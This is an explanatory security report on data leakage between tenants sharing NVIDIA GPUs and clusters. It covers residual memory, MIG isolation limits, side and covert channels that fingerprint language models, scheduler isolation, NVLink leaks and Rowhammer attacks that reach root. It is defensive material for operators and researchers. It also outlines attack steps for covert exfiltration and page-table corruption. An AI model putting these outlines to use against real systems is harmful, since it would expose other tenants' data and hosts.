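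Another user on a cluster could not normally read these copies, because operating systems keep different accounts' processes apart and zero memory before giving it to a new process. The intruding program in this experiment ran under the same account as the server. The copies matter more if an attacker takes over the server, or if a crash writes the server's memory to a file that others can open. In the tested default configuration, one of the programs, LM Studio, also wrote prompts to a log file, where the researchers could still read them days later.

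Clearing also does not protect data that a server keeps on purpose. In the same study, one user of the llama.cpp server loaded another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts, because the server checked that the user had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to that user.

### Testing a cluster with two jobs

An operator can find out how a particular machine behaves by adapting the canary test that Trail of Bits used for LeftoverLocals. It needs two accounts that belong to the operator and a GPU that no one else is using, so that the test cannot expose real users' data. For global memory, it can run as follows:

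1. Record the GPU's serial number, the driver and firmware versions, and the settings for error correction, persistence mode and process isolation.
2. Choose a new random value and search the GPU's memory for it. It should not be there.
3. Submit a job from the first account that fills as much global memory as it can with the value, adding each location's position, and then exits.
4. Submit a job from the second account to the same GPU. It requests as much memory as it can, copies the contents without writing to them first, and searches the copy for the value.
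5. Repeat the test with the first job ending in different ways, including a crash and the scheduler's time limit.

A long random value is better than a simple one such as 123, which could appear in memory by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues used identifiers with 122 random bits. An 80 GB memory has room for about five billion of them, so the probability that one would turn up by accident is about

5 × 10⁹ ÷ 2¹²² ≈ 10⁻²⁷

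The test also needs a case where the value should appear. The operator can have one process write the value, release the memory to its own allocator and request it again, or can repeat the two-job test on a spare machine with clearing turned off. If the search still finds nothing, the test is faulty, perhaps because the compiler deleted the reads, and its clean results are not evidence that memory was cleared.

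The second job should report all non-zero data it finds, including the canary value. The page-table fragments in AMD's 2026 flaw came from the driver, so a search for the canary value alone would have missed them. The job should also report how much memory it read. If it read 76 GB of 80 GB, the result does not cover the remaining 5%.

Testing on-chip local memory requires a writer program and a listener program that repeatedly launch their kernels. On a cluster that lets users share a GPU, the two should run at the same time, since that is when local memory passes between jobs most often. On a cluster that gives each job its own GPU, the listener should start as soon as the writer's job ends. Trail of Bits published versions of both programs for OpenCL and Vulkan. On an AMD GPU, running them with process isolation off and then on shows whether the setting has taken effect. Registers are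 harder to test because compilers do not normally produce code that reads a register before writing to it.

One clean run is weak evidence that no leak exists, especially if the leak would depend on timing. If a leak occurs with probability *p* in each run, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so 300 clean runs would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the leak occurs in fewer than 1% of runs under those conditions. The operator has to repeat the test after any change to the driver or settings.

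## NVIDIA Multi-Instance GPU: what it separates and what still leaks

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) keeps tenants' data separate by splitting a GPU into instances, each with its own compute units and its own part of global memory. While two tenants run in separate instances, neither can receive registers, on-chip local memory or global memory that the other has used. Clearing memory between jobs still matters, because each new job in an instance uses the same hardware as the job before it. The instances also share some smaller parts of the GPU, which researchers have used to find out what a neighbouring tenant is running.

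### What an instance gets of its own

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with the A100 and has kept it in later data-centre GPUs such as the H100, H200 and B200. In the MIG user guide, NVIDIA (2025) promises each instance "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". A read request leaves the compute unit through a port on the crossbar, the network that carries memory traffic across the chip. It goes to a bank of L2 cache and, if the data is not there, goes on through a memory controller and a memory channel to the chips that hold it. According to NVIDIA, each of these parts belongs to only one instance.

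An administrator builds each instance from compute slices and memory slices. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a chapter of the same guide, defines a compute slice as about a seventh of the GPU's compute units and a memory slice as about an eighth of its global memory, with the matching share of L2 cache and bandwidth. An A100 with 40 GB therefore has seven compute slices and eight memory slices of 5 GB. The smallest instance combines one of each, so seven such instances use 35 GB and leave one memory slice idle. Two instances with 20 GB each use all the memory but only six of the seven compute slices.

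The administrator can also divide one instance into several compute instances. These have their own compute units but share the parent instance's memory, so they are much weaker boundaries between tenants. Registers and on-chip local memory stay separate, but global memory that one compute instance frees can go to another.

### Why leftovers stay inside an instance

LeftoverLocals and the register leak both require the intruder's kernel to run on a compute unit that the victim's kernel has just used. Two MIG instances share no compute units, so neither leak can happen between them. NVIDIA's driver source code shows that each instance also has its own pool of global memory, so whatever a program frees goes back to the instance it came from.

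In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues tested whether an H100 keeps the L2 caches of different instances separate. A program in one instance filled its whole share of the cache, then checked whether activity in another instance had pushed any of its data out. Ordinary reads, writes and atomic operations did not, but whenever a program destroyed its context, the GPU emptied the L2 caches of all the instances. This can slow down other instances, but it doesn't reveal what the cache contained.

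These tests concern the cache. An operator can check the rest of the separation by running the two-job canary test with the writer in one instance and the listener in another at the same time.

MIG does not isolate jobs that use the same instance one after another. A scheduler can assign instances to jobs as if they were small GPUs, so each new job on an instance gets the compute units and memory slices that the previous job used. As on an undivided GPU, whether the new job can read leftover data depends on how the driver and firmware clear those units and slices.

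### Time-slicing, MPS and virtual GPUs compared

The other ways of sharing a GPU rely more on clearing leftover data than MIG does. The table compares them for two tenants using the GPU during the same period.

| Method | Compute units | Global memory | What can pass to the other tenant if nothing clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Tenants take turns | One common pool | On-chip data at each turn, and freed global memory |
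| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Tenants can use the same unit at the same moment | One common pool | On-chip data when a thread block ends, and freed global memory |
| Virtual GPUs that take turns | Tenants take turns | A fixed share for each virtual machine | On-chip data at each turn |
| Compute instances inside one MIG instance | Separate | One common pool | Freed global memory |
| Separate MIG instances | Separate | Separate | Nothing, as long as both instances exist |

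MPS can limit a program to a percentage of the compute units, but *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of side channels, points out that this division is only logical. The program doesn't stay on the same units while it runs, so the limit doesn't keep two programs' on-chip data apart.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues write in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that MPS runs all programs in one GPU context without separate address spaces, and that strangers in a cloud must therefore not share a GPU this way. This description probably fits older GPUs, where MPS programs did share an address space, but the advice is still sound because on-chip data can leak with or without separate address spaces.

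MLOPart, a newer MPS option, looks more like MIG. It splits each GPU in NVIDIA's DGX B200 and B300 systems into two devices, each with 70 of the GPU's 148 compute units and its own allocation of memory. Users can set it up without administrator rights. NVIDIA states that MLOPart does not enforce strict memory isolation, so it isn't a substitute for MIG, and an operator should not rely on it to separate tenants.

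Zhang and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's vGPU software divides a GPU's memory among virtual machines but lets them take turns on all the compute units, unless an administrator places each virtual GPU in a MIG instance. At the time of their study, they had found no cloud provider that used vGPU to share GPUs between customers, while a growing number rented out MIG instances.

### When an administrator destroys an instance

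The separation between instances lasts only as long as the instances do. For example, NVIDIA suggests running seven instances during the day for light AI workloads and replacing them with one large instance at night to train a model. The training job then gets memory that the seven daytime tenants used.

The driver's source code indicates that NVIDIA intended to clear this memory. According to a comment in the file that manages MIG, each instance has its own scrubber, the part of the driver that overwrites freed memory. The driver sets up the scrubber when it creates the instance and removes it when the instance becomes invalid. Before destroying an instance, the driver checks that no program is still using it.

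The scrubber runs in the background, so some freed memory may not yet be cleared when the administrator removes the instance. The driver waits for the scrubber to finish, but if this takes too long, it logs an error and shuts the scrubber down anyway. Depending on other parts of the driver, a later check might catch the remaining pages, or the next instance might receive them with old data still in them, though this is a possible failure rather than a demonstrated leak.

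The source files have copyright dates up to 2022 and 2023, so newer drivers may behave differently. The files deal with global memory and don't show whether registers and on-chip local memory are clear when compute units move to a new instance.

An administrator could easily run a direct test. A program in each of seven small instances fills its memory with a different canary value and exits. The administrator then destroys the instances and creates one large one, where another program searches all the memory for the seven values. The different values would show which old instance any leftover data came from. Starting the large instance immediately would test the scrubber when it is most likely to be behind.

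Changing the partitions has caused at least one security problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could corrupt data or freeze the GPU during the change, because the driver did not safely initialise the resources that route memory traffic. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency response team, rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 but lists no impact on confidentiality, so it is not evidence that one tenant could read another's data.

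### The shared address-translation cache

The attacks across MIG instances described below are all side channels or covert channels. They reveal a neighbour's activity but not the contents of its memory.

Zhang and colleagues published what they believed was the first such attack in 2023. They examined translation lookaside buffers, or TLBs, which are caches for addresses. A GPU program uses virtual addresses, and the GPU has to find the physical location of each one in a page table. A TLB stores recent results so that the GPU doesn't have to repeat the search. NVIDIA published no details of its TLBs, so the researchers first had to work out how they were organised:

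1. They used an address, which put its translation in the TLB.
2. They changed the translation in the page table, but left the old copy in the TLB.
3. They accessed other addresses that might push the old copy out.
4. They used the original address again. If the GPU went to the old location, the copy was still in the TLB. If it went to the new one, the copy was gone.

The results showed that all MIG instances on the A100 and other Ampere GPUs share one last-level TLB. Each instance also has smaller TLBs of its own, which normally handle nearly all its requests, so an attacker has to create unusual memory traffic to cause competition for the shared one.

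This competition let two cooperating programs send messages between instances, including on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. In a preliminary side-channel experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored the shared TLB and identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a program in another instance was using. Gu and colleagues note that this side channel worked only while the victim was loading a model.

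Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a developer ticket, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published a year later. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has since said it mitigated the TLB side channel on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

### The connection to the CPU

MIG divides the hardware inside the GPU, but all the instances use the same PCIe bus to exchange data with the CPU. Miao and colleagues found that the instances compete for the bus's bandwidth, since MIG does not give each a fixed share. One tenant's transfers can therefore slow another's, and the researchers used this effect to create a covert channel and a side channel between instances. They reported this to NVIDIA in February 2024, and the company acknowledged receipt.

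How much this reveals depends on how often the victim moves data. Gu and colleagues point out that the PCIe attacks on neural networks assumed either that the victim was training a model or that the model was too large for GPU memory. A model that fits in memory and only answers prompts causes little traffic once it has loaded. Other devices on the bus also add noise.

### Memory barriers on the H100

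The attack in *Behind Bars* works even when the victim's model fits in GPU memory. It uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. Programs rarely issue them directly, but on the H100 the driver causes them whenever a program launches a kernel, frees or copies memory, or creates or destroys a context.

Gu and colleagues discovered the effect with NVIDIA's own profiler, which counts events inside the GPU. They ran a kernel that only counted upwards in one instance, and it caused about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. The number rose to about 43,000 when a program in another instance launched kernels continuously. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, so a barrier in one instance affected the cache in every other.

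An ordinary user often can't run the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect they could time. One kind of read, which NVIDIA's compiler uses when the order of memory operations matters, took about 0.7% longer while the neighbour was launching kernels. The difference is only about ten clock cycles in 1,600, but the timings were so steady that the slow reads stood out when thousands of threads made them at once.

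#### Identifying the model

A language model's kernels take different amounts of time, so each model has its own pattern of kernel launch times. One answer from the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo model involved about 19,000 kernel launches.

The researchers recorded 300 timing traces for each of 20 public language models, varying the prompts. Each trace lasted three seconds, with a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds. They trained a neural network to recognise each model from its traces and tested it on traces it had not seen. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.3%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

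This is strong evidence that launch patterns differ between models, but the attacker chose from a list that always included the victim's model. A real victim might run a private model, and the classifier would then return whichever public model looked most similar.

#### Counting tokens

A language model first processes the whole prompt in a few long kernels and then generates the answer with many short ones, so the two stages look different in the timing trace. Because the model generates one token at a time, the length of the second stage indicates how many tokens it produced. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers identified the exact token count 97.4% of the time.

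The duration of the first stage can reveal the size of the prompt in the same way, although this was very difficult for Llama 3.2 1B because it processed prompts too quickly. The attacker doesn't learn any of the words, but can guess the kind of request. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a request for a summary.

These counts assume the model handles one prompt at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker can see a set of answer lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG users often run one prompt at a time, because an operator with many users would give the model a whole GPU. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how people use MIG.

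#### Which GPUs the attack affects

The H200 gave the same results as the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel did not cause a barrier that other instances could detect. Two cooperating programs could still communicate, but the attack on language models did not work. Drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 made no difference on either generation. The researchers couldn't test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released a driver for the combination.

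A victim can hide its pattern by issuing random barriers, but doing so in the same instance considerably slows its own memory operations. Merging many short kernels into a few long ones also helps, though this is hard when the kernels come from closed-source libraries.

The researchers informed NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA asked them to delay publication for three months and lifted the embargo on 13 October. It gave no details of a fix for Hopper GPUs, but said that the newer Blackwell generation had stronger isolation between instances, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. This suggests that the attack would be weaker on Blackwell, but not necessarily impossible.

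### Page migration on the GH200

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more shared components in NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU and an Arm-based CPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. If it reads the same region often enough, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

The GPU uses access counters to decide when to move data. Each counter counts reads to a 2 MB region of physical memory. When the count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the program read last. The researchers worked out that the GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and that MIG instances share them all. When a set is full, a newly used region takes over an older region's counter, and the older region's count is lost.

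#### Two ways to detect a neighbour

In the attack on the counters, the spy might read one of its own pages 254 times, wait, and then read it twice more. If the neighbour's memory accesses take over the counter during the wait, the count starts again and the two extra reads don't move the page. Otherwise, they move it to the GPU's own memory. The spy can tell which happened by timing a read of the page, because reads from the GPU's own memory are faster.

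An attacker doesn't normally know the physical addresses that determine which set a page belongs to. Nazaraliyev and colleagues solved this by requesting a single 512 MB block, whose 256 regions of 2 MB always cover all 256 counters.

The counters can also keep their counts after a process exits. In one test, a process read a page 128 times and exited, and a new process then read the same physical page another 128 times. If another process had kept the GPU active in between, the old count remained, so the page moved. If the GPU had been idle, the driver reset all the counters when the new process started. A leftover count shows how often someone used a region but not what it contained. The researchers estimate that a spy could use leftover counts to measure a victim's number of accesses to within 5%.

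The second attack measures how long the driver takes to move a page. The spy can normally make another 20 to 30 reads before the driver finishes. The move takes longer when the driver is also handling requests from other tenants, such as requests to allocate memory or launch a program. Tenants in separate MIG instances on a GH200 still share a driver, because NVIDIA's vGPU software, which would give each tenant its own, doesn't support Arm processors.

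#### What the spy learned

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the driver's delays to identify, with about 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models a tenant was running. They also distinguished 25 sample GPU programs with about 94% accuracy, and CPU benchmark programs with 89% accuracy, even though the victim didn't use the GPU in the CPU tests.

The researchers' explanation for the CPU result seems incomplete. They attribute the delays to a lock that the driver needs while it reads a process's memory map. But each process has its own lock, so one tenant's use of its lock should not directly delay another tenant's page. Competition for the driver or the CPU may be part of the cause.

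The researchers also trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a different GH200 from the cloud provider Lambda. It identified the right model 72% of the time, a more realistic figure for an attacker who can't measure the victim's machine beforehand. The classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker who began monitoring after the model had started would probably learn less.

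The researchers ran Google's Gemma 3 1B on 20 prompts and estimated the total number of tokens in each prompt and answer from the time between the start of the program and the disturbance at its end. The average error was 4.6 tokens. They tested on separate recordings, but these seem to come from the same 20 prompts, so the error could be larger for new ones. An inference server that keeps running between prompts might not produce the same signal.

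The counter-based attack identified ten GPU programs with nearly 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had modified the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory, because a program that uses only the GPU's memory doesn't affect the counters.

#### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. Its reasons were that the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between the GH200's processors.

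Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks don't require the victim and the spy to share the physical NVLink connection. They added that on machines with several GH200s, tenants can still affect each other through the driver.

NVIDIA is right that the demonstrated leaks are coarse, since they let an attacker identify programs and estimate lengths but don't expose text or weights. Its answer about NVLink is less convincing, because the counters and the driver are separate from the link. The practical risk depends on whether any operator gives strangers separate MIG instances on one GH200. If one does, those tenants don't have the complete isolation that NVIDIA's description of MIG suggests. The researchers propose giving each instance its own group of counters and separating the driver's work for different instances.

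### Sending data out of an instance

The same shared parts can serve as covert channels that carry actual data. To use one, an attacker must already have a program running in the victim's instance, for example through a tampered software library. That program can read the victim's data normally and needs the channel only to send the data past a firewall or other restriction.

Errors reduce the amount of useful data a channel can carry. If a fraction *e* of the bits arrives wrong, the capacity is

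capacity = raw speed × (1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

For the GH200's counters, with a raw speed of 8,500 bits per second and an error rate of 1.5%, this gives

8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bits per second

Gu and colleagues reported their result as a capacity. The other capacities in the table were calculated with the same formula from the published speeds and error rates. The GH200 figures are approximate because Nazaraliyev and colleagues also counted missing and extra bits as errors.

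| Shared part | GPU | Raw speed (bits per second) | Error rate | Capacity (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-translation cache | Ampere generation, in a commercial cloud | 31,000 | 0.2% | 30,000 |
| Memory barriers | H100 | Varied | Varied | 1,570 |
| Access counters, one set | GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| Access counters, two sets | GH200 | 15,500 | About 5% | 11,000 |
| Driver delays | GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 |

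These channels are a much greater danger to passwords and keys than to large files. Even the slowest could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.16 seconds, but a gigabyte would take about three days over the fastest and nearly two months over the slowest.

Other activity on the GPU slows the channels but doesn't necessarily stop them. The address-translation channel still carried more than 25,000 bits per second while the victim trained a neural network. When two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second, the H100 channel's capacity fell by about half, to 770 bits per second. The channel based on driver delays was the least reliable, and only about half of its runs succeeded.

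### Side channels on other kinds of shared GPU

Tenants who share a GPU without MIG share more of its hardware, so a spy can measure more. Miao and colleagues demonstrated four further channels under MPS, one of which used the GPU's memory clock speed. On a GeForce RTX 3080, the clock ran at 405 MHz when the GPU was idle and rose to 9,251 MHz when any program launched a kernel, even an empty one. Another process could read the clock speed through one of NVIDIA's monitoring functions without administrator rights.

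The other three channels used the GPU's circuits for encoding video, decoding video and processing JPEG images. For example, the time the video encoder stayed fully busy was proportional to the video's length, frame rate, width and height. MIG assigns these circuits to particular instances, so Miao and colleagues did not present these channels as ways to leak information between instances.

Switching between contexts on a time-sliced GPU creates a side channel. The 2020 study *Leaky DNN*, cited by Gu and colleagues, used it to steal details of a neural network. Virtual machines don't remove the problem either, since earlier researchers had used the PCIe bus as a covert channel between virtual machines with GPUs. Giving each virtual machine its own driver should prevent the direct competition that *PAGE404* exploits. But all these drivers depend on one manager on the host, and Nazaraliyev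 and colleagues suspect that similar delays could appear there, though they have not tested this.

AMD's MI300X has a partition mode similar to MIG, called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX). Gu and colleagues couldn't try their attack on it because they had no access to the hardware, but they sent AMD their findings. After an internal investigation, AMD told them it would publish a security brief advising customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

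## Shared nodes and exclusive nodes on a cluster

MIG controls sharing inside one GPU, while the cluster's scheduler controls who shares the rest of the machine. The scheduler can give a job part of a GPU, whole GPUs in a node where other users' jobs are running, or a whole node. Exclusive allocation gives a job whole nodes, so other users can't run there at the same time. But the next job receives the same GPUs, so the operator still has to clear leftover data from them between jobs.

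### How a scheduler assigns GPUs

A user submits a job with a request for hardware, such as two GPUs for six hours. The scheduler queues the job until enough hardware is free, then starts the job's processes on a node and records which GPUs they may use.

Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can assign a job whole GPUs, MIG instances, or shares of an ordinary GPU, called shards. Several jobs can run at once on a GPU divided into shards. Slurm does not isolate these jobs from each other, so their separation depends on time-slicing or MPS. When a job receives whole GPUs, other users' jobs can still run on the node's remaining GPUs. Prout and colleagues explain that schedulers let several users' jobs run on one node by default because this keeps more of the hardware busy. A user who wants exclusive use of a node has to request it.

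Schedulers commonly set an environment variable that lists a job's GPUs. CUDA programs follow it, but the user can change it to reach other GPUs, so a firm limit has to come from the operating system. Under Linux, each NVIDIA GPU appears as a file in `/dev`, and a program must open that file to use the GPU. On MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputers, the system changes the file's permissions so that only the user assigned the GPU can open it. The Slurm scheduler can use control groups, a Linux feature for restricting a set of processes, to block a job from opening other GPUs' files. Neither method separates two jobs on the same undivided GPU, because both jobs need to open the same file.

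The table compares the arrangements. It assumes that these limits work and that nothing clears the GPUs.

| What a job receives | Leftover data while both jobs run | Leftover data for the next job | Side channels | If a user takes over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A share of an undivided GPU | Other users can read it | Can remain on the GPU | Many, inside the GPU | Every job on the node is exposed |
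| A MIG instance | Stays inside the instance | Can remain in the instance | Through parts that instances share | Every job on the node is exposed |
| Whole GPUs in a shared node | Stays on the job's own GPUs | Can remain on those GPUs | Through links between GPUs and the host | Every job on the node is exposed |
| A whole node | No other user is on the node | Can remain on every GPU in the node | None inside the node | Later jobs are exposed, and possibly other nodes |

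The next job can find leftover data in every row, including the last. An intruder may also be able to target a particular victim's node. By default, schedulers show users each other's queued and running jobs, and Slurm lets a user request a node by name. An intruder could look up where a victim's job is running, submit a job for the same node and wait. If no other job ran there first, exclusive allocation would give the intruder all the GPUs the victim had just used.

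### One user per node at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Prout and colleagues describe how Lincoln Laboratory changed its scheduling to separate users. They were also concerned about reliability because a job that uses too much memory can crash its node and end every other job there. Exclusive jobs avoid this but leave much of the hardware idle when a user runs many small jobs, such as the same simulation with hundreds of different settings.

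The laboratory therefore assigns each node to a user instead of a single job. Once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can use the remaining capacity. Many small jobs can then share a node without exposing one user's data to another.

The laboratory kept its other protections because some nodes, including those for login, data transfer and interactive debugging, still have several users at once. It hides each user's processes from other users and restricts what users can see in the scheduler's queue. Users can log in directly only to nodes where they have a job running.

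Hiding processes and queue entries matters because, on a shared node with default settings, any user can list other users' processes and the commands that started them. A command often includes the name of a model or the path to its files. An intruder on the node could therefore learn which model a victim is running from a process list, without the timing measurements that side-channel researchers use for the same purpose.

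Other centres may not follow Lincoln Laboratory's practice, so a user elsewhere needs to ask the operator whether other users can run jobs on the same GPU or node, and what happens to a GPU after a job ends.

### Clearing a node at the end of a job

Schedulers can run a script, which Slurm calls an epilog, on a node after each job. Lincoln Laboratory's epilog clears GPUs using vendor-provided steps. Prout and colleagues do not list these steps, so their account does not show which kinds of memory the script clears.

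There is good reason to have the scheduler clear GPU memory between jobs, because it has a record of which user owns each job and the GPU does not. Some current drivers overwrite global memory when a program frees it, so it is too general to say that GPUs do not clear memory before reassignment. But an operator who has not tested the driver has no reason to rely on it to do this.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also warns that a job can leave data in memory and GPUs. It strongly recommends cleaning nodes between jobs, for example by resetting GPUs, rebooting nodes, checking firmware and checking that important files have not changed. When hardware passes from one tenant to another, NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* similarly tells operators to wipe memory, make sure that all firmware is in a known good state and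 erase temporary local storage.

Based on this advice, a script at the end of a job could do the following:

1. End any processes the job left behind, and confirm that none still has a GPU open.
2. Clear each GPU's global memory, on-chip local memory and registers, using the vendor's tools.
3. Reset the GPU, or reboot the node if no other user is on it.
4. Check the GPU's error counters, its firmware version and settings such as error correction.
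5. Return the node to the queue only if every step succeeded.

The last step keeps an uncleared GPU from going to the next user if the script fails. Running the clearing step again before each new job would also cover nodes that crashed before the script finished. A reset alone is not enough, because Maurice and colleagues found in 2014 that data in global memory could survive one.

Exclusive allocation makes this procedure easier. On a shared node, the script can clear the GPUs that a job has released, but a reboot would end every other job on the node. If each node is allocated to one user at a time, the operator can reboot only when the node passes to a new user and run the same user's jobs back to back.

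NIST has since published a more formal set of controls, which adapts 60 controls from its general catalogue to high-performance computing. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*.

### What exclusive nodes cost

The main cost of exclusive allocation is idle GPUs. If a node has *N* GPUs and a job uses *k* of them, the idle share is

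(*N* − *k*) ÷ *N*

Under exclusive allocation, a job that needs one GPU in an eight-GPU node leaves the other seven idle. Large training runs leave almost no GPUs idle because they use all eight in each node.

Lincoln Laboratory's approach greatly reduces the waste when one user has many small jobs. If a user runs 100 single-GPU jobs on eight-GPU nodes, with one job per node, they occupy 100 nodes and leave 700 GPUs idle. If that user's jobs can share nodes, they need only 13 nodes and leave four GPUs idle. But if the jobs belong to 100 different users, each user still needs a separate node, and 700 GPUs sit idle. A university cluster where many students each need one GPU would therefore gain little. It may be better there to let users share nodes but assign each job whole GPUs, with firm device limits and clearing after each job.

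Cleaning also takes time. Overwriting GPU memory takes a fraction of a second, but a reboot can take minutes. If a reboot takes ten minutes, running one after every one-hour job uses

10 ÷ (60 + 10) = 14%

of the node's time. After a 24-hour job, the share is only 0.7%. NIST says operators must balance cleaning against keeping the system in use. These figures suggest clearing GPUs after every job and keeping reboots for long jobs or a change of user.

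Data centres are under commercial pressure to share accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, notes that AI data centres may divide accelerators into fractions to maximise their use, and lists side channels and data leakage between tenants among the resulting risks.

### Leaks between GPUs in the same node

Two users with different GPUs in one node do not share registers, on-chip local memory or global memory, but their GPUs may share connections. Large models need several GPUs that exchange data quickly, so NVIDIA connects GPUs within a server through NVLink. The GPUs can also share the PCIe bus, which Miao and colleagues used to observe activity across MIG instances.

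#### Watching another GPU's cache

Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, examined a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that each GPU's L2 cache holds data from that GPU's own memory, even when a program on another GPU requested the data. A spy on one GPU could therefore affect the cache of another:

1. The spy reserved memory on the victim's GPU and read it over NVLink, which filled part of the victim's L2 cache.
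2. It waited while the victim ran.
3. It read the same memory again and timed each read. A slow read meant that the victim had pushed the spy's data out of that part of the cache.

The spy detected which parts of the cache the victim used, but not their contents. It could use this pattern to identify the program on the other GPU and to estimate the number of neurons in one layer of a machine-learning model.

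As a covert channel, the shared cache carried 3.95 megabytes per second with an error rate of 1.3%. At that speed, a gigabyte would take about four minutes, compared with about three days over the fastest MIG channel. A malicious program inside a victim's job could therefore send large files, including model weights, through the cache.

The attack requires the spy to reserve memory on the victim's GPU, so a scheduler that stops a job from opening other users' GPUs should block it. Dutta and colleagues did not test this defence. The attack is still a strong reason to enforce device limits through the operating system instead of an environment variable.

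#### Measuring traffic on NVLink

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured the links on a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and on rented Google Cloud machines with eight V100 GPUs. They found two ways to observe another program's traffic.

The first was timing. When two programs sent data over the same link, they slowed each other down. A covert channel based on these delays carried about 70,000 bits per second with a 4.8% error rate.

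The second used NVIDIA's performance counters, which help programmers measure how much data their software moves. Some counters included only the user's own traffic, but others gave the total for the link, including other users' data. When a victim used the graphics program Blender to render five frames of an animation, the spy's counters showed five separate bursts.

Zhang and colleagues used such traces to identify which of 18 applications a victim was running, with an F1 score of 97.8%, and which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering, with a score of 91.6%. In the second test, the program was the same each time, so the differences came from the victim's data.

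The counters also leaked information between virtual machines on Google Cloud, even though the machines used different GPUs and did not communicate. The spy could identify the character with an F1 score above 88%. NVIDIA had released a driver update that lets administrators restrict the counters, but cloud customers can usually choose their own driver, so the spy could install an older one without the victim having to change anything.

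An ordinary cluster user cannot replace the driver, so an operator can close this route by restricting the counters. The timing leak should also be hard to use under device limits. Each link on the tested machines joined two particular GPUs, so a spy who can open only one of them cannot send data across the link to cause delays. This fits the cloud results, where isolation between virtual machines prevented the timing attack but not the use of counters.

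These results leave the risk on newer machines uncertain because the tests did not cover NVSwitch, the switch that connects GPUs in later servers, or the third version of NVLink. In principle, traffic between two users' separate groups of GPUs could compete inside a switch.

Exclusive nodes may also separate users less completely on newer systems. Guo and Tomlinson note that NVLink can connect accelerators throughout a rack. Two users could then each have a whole node and still share NVLink hardware. To prevent this, an operator would have to assign whole racks. Otherwise, the operator would have to rely on the switch to keep users' traffic apart.

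### Rowhammer attacks on a shared GPU

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An intruder can use it to change protected data, so it is neither a leak of residual data nor a side channel, but the changes can give the intruder access to other data.

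*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA does not disclose how addresses map to memory rows, so the researchers inferred the mapping from small differences in access time. A single thread was also too slow for the attack, because the memory restores the charge in every row about every 22 milliseconds. With many threads, they made nearly 500,000 row accesses in that time, about five times as many as one thread could make.

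The memory chips also have a defence, which tracks frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed this tracking by mixing accesses to the important row with accesses to decoy rows.

Researchers found eight bit flips in four memory banks of one GPU, which together held about 1% of its memory. One flip could ruin a neural network. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which use five bits for an exponent that sets the scale. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. In tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

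The attack required the intruder and the victim to share a GPU, because the victim's weights had to be next to memory the intruder could access. Giving each user a whole GPU prevents this kind of damage. The attack also required error correction (ECC) to be off, and NVIDIA advised turning it on.

### From flipped bits to control of the host

GPUHammer damaged models but did not take over the host computer. Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went further by changing the GPU's page tables. In outline, they worked as follows:

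1. The intruder found places in GPU memory where bits would flip.
2. The intruder made the driver put a page table in one of those places.
3. Hammering changed an entry in that table so that it led to another page table.
4. The intruder edited the second table with ordinary writes and gained access to memory belonging to other programs or to the host.

The intruder could use access to the host's memory to become root, the Linux user with full administrator rights. ECC still stopped all three attacks because they flipped too few bits.

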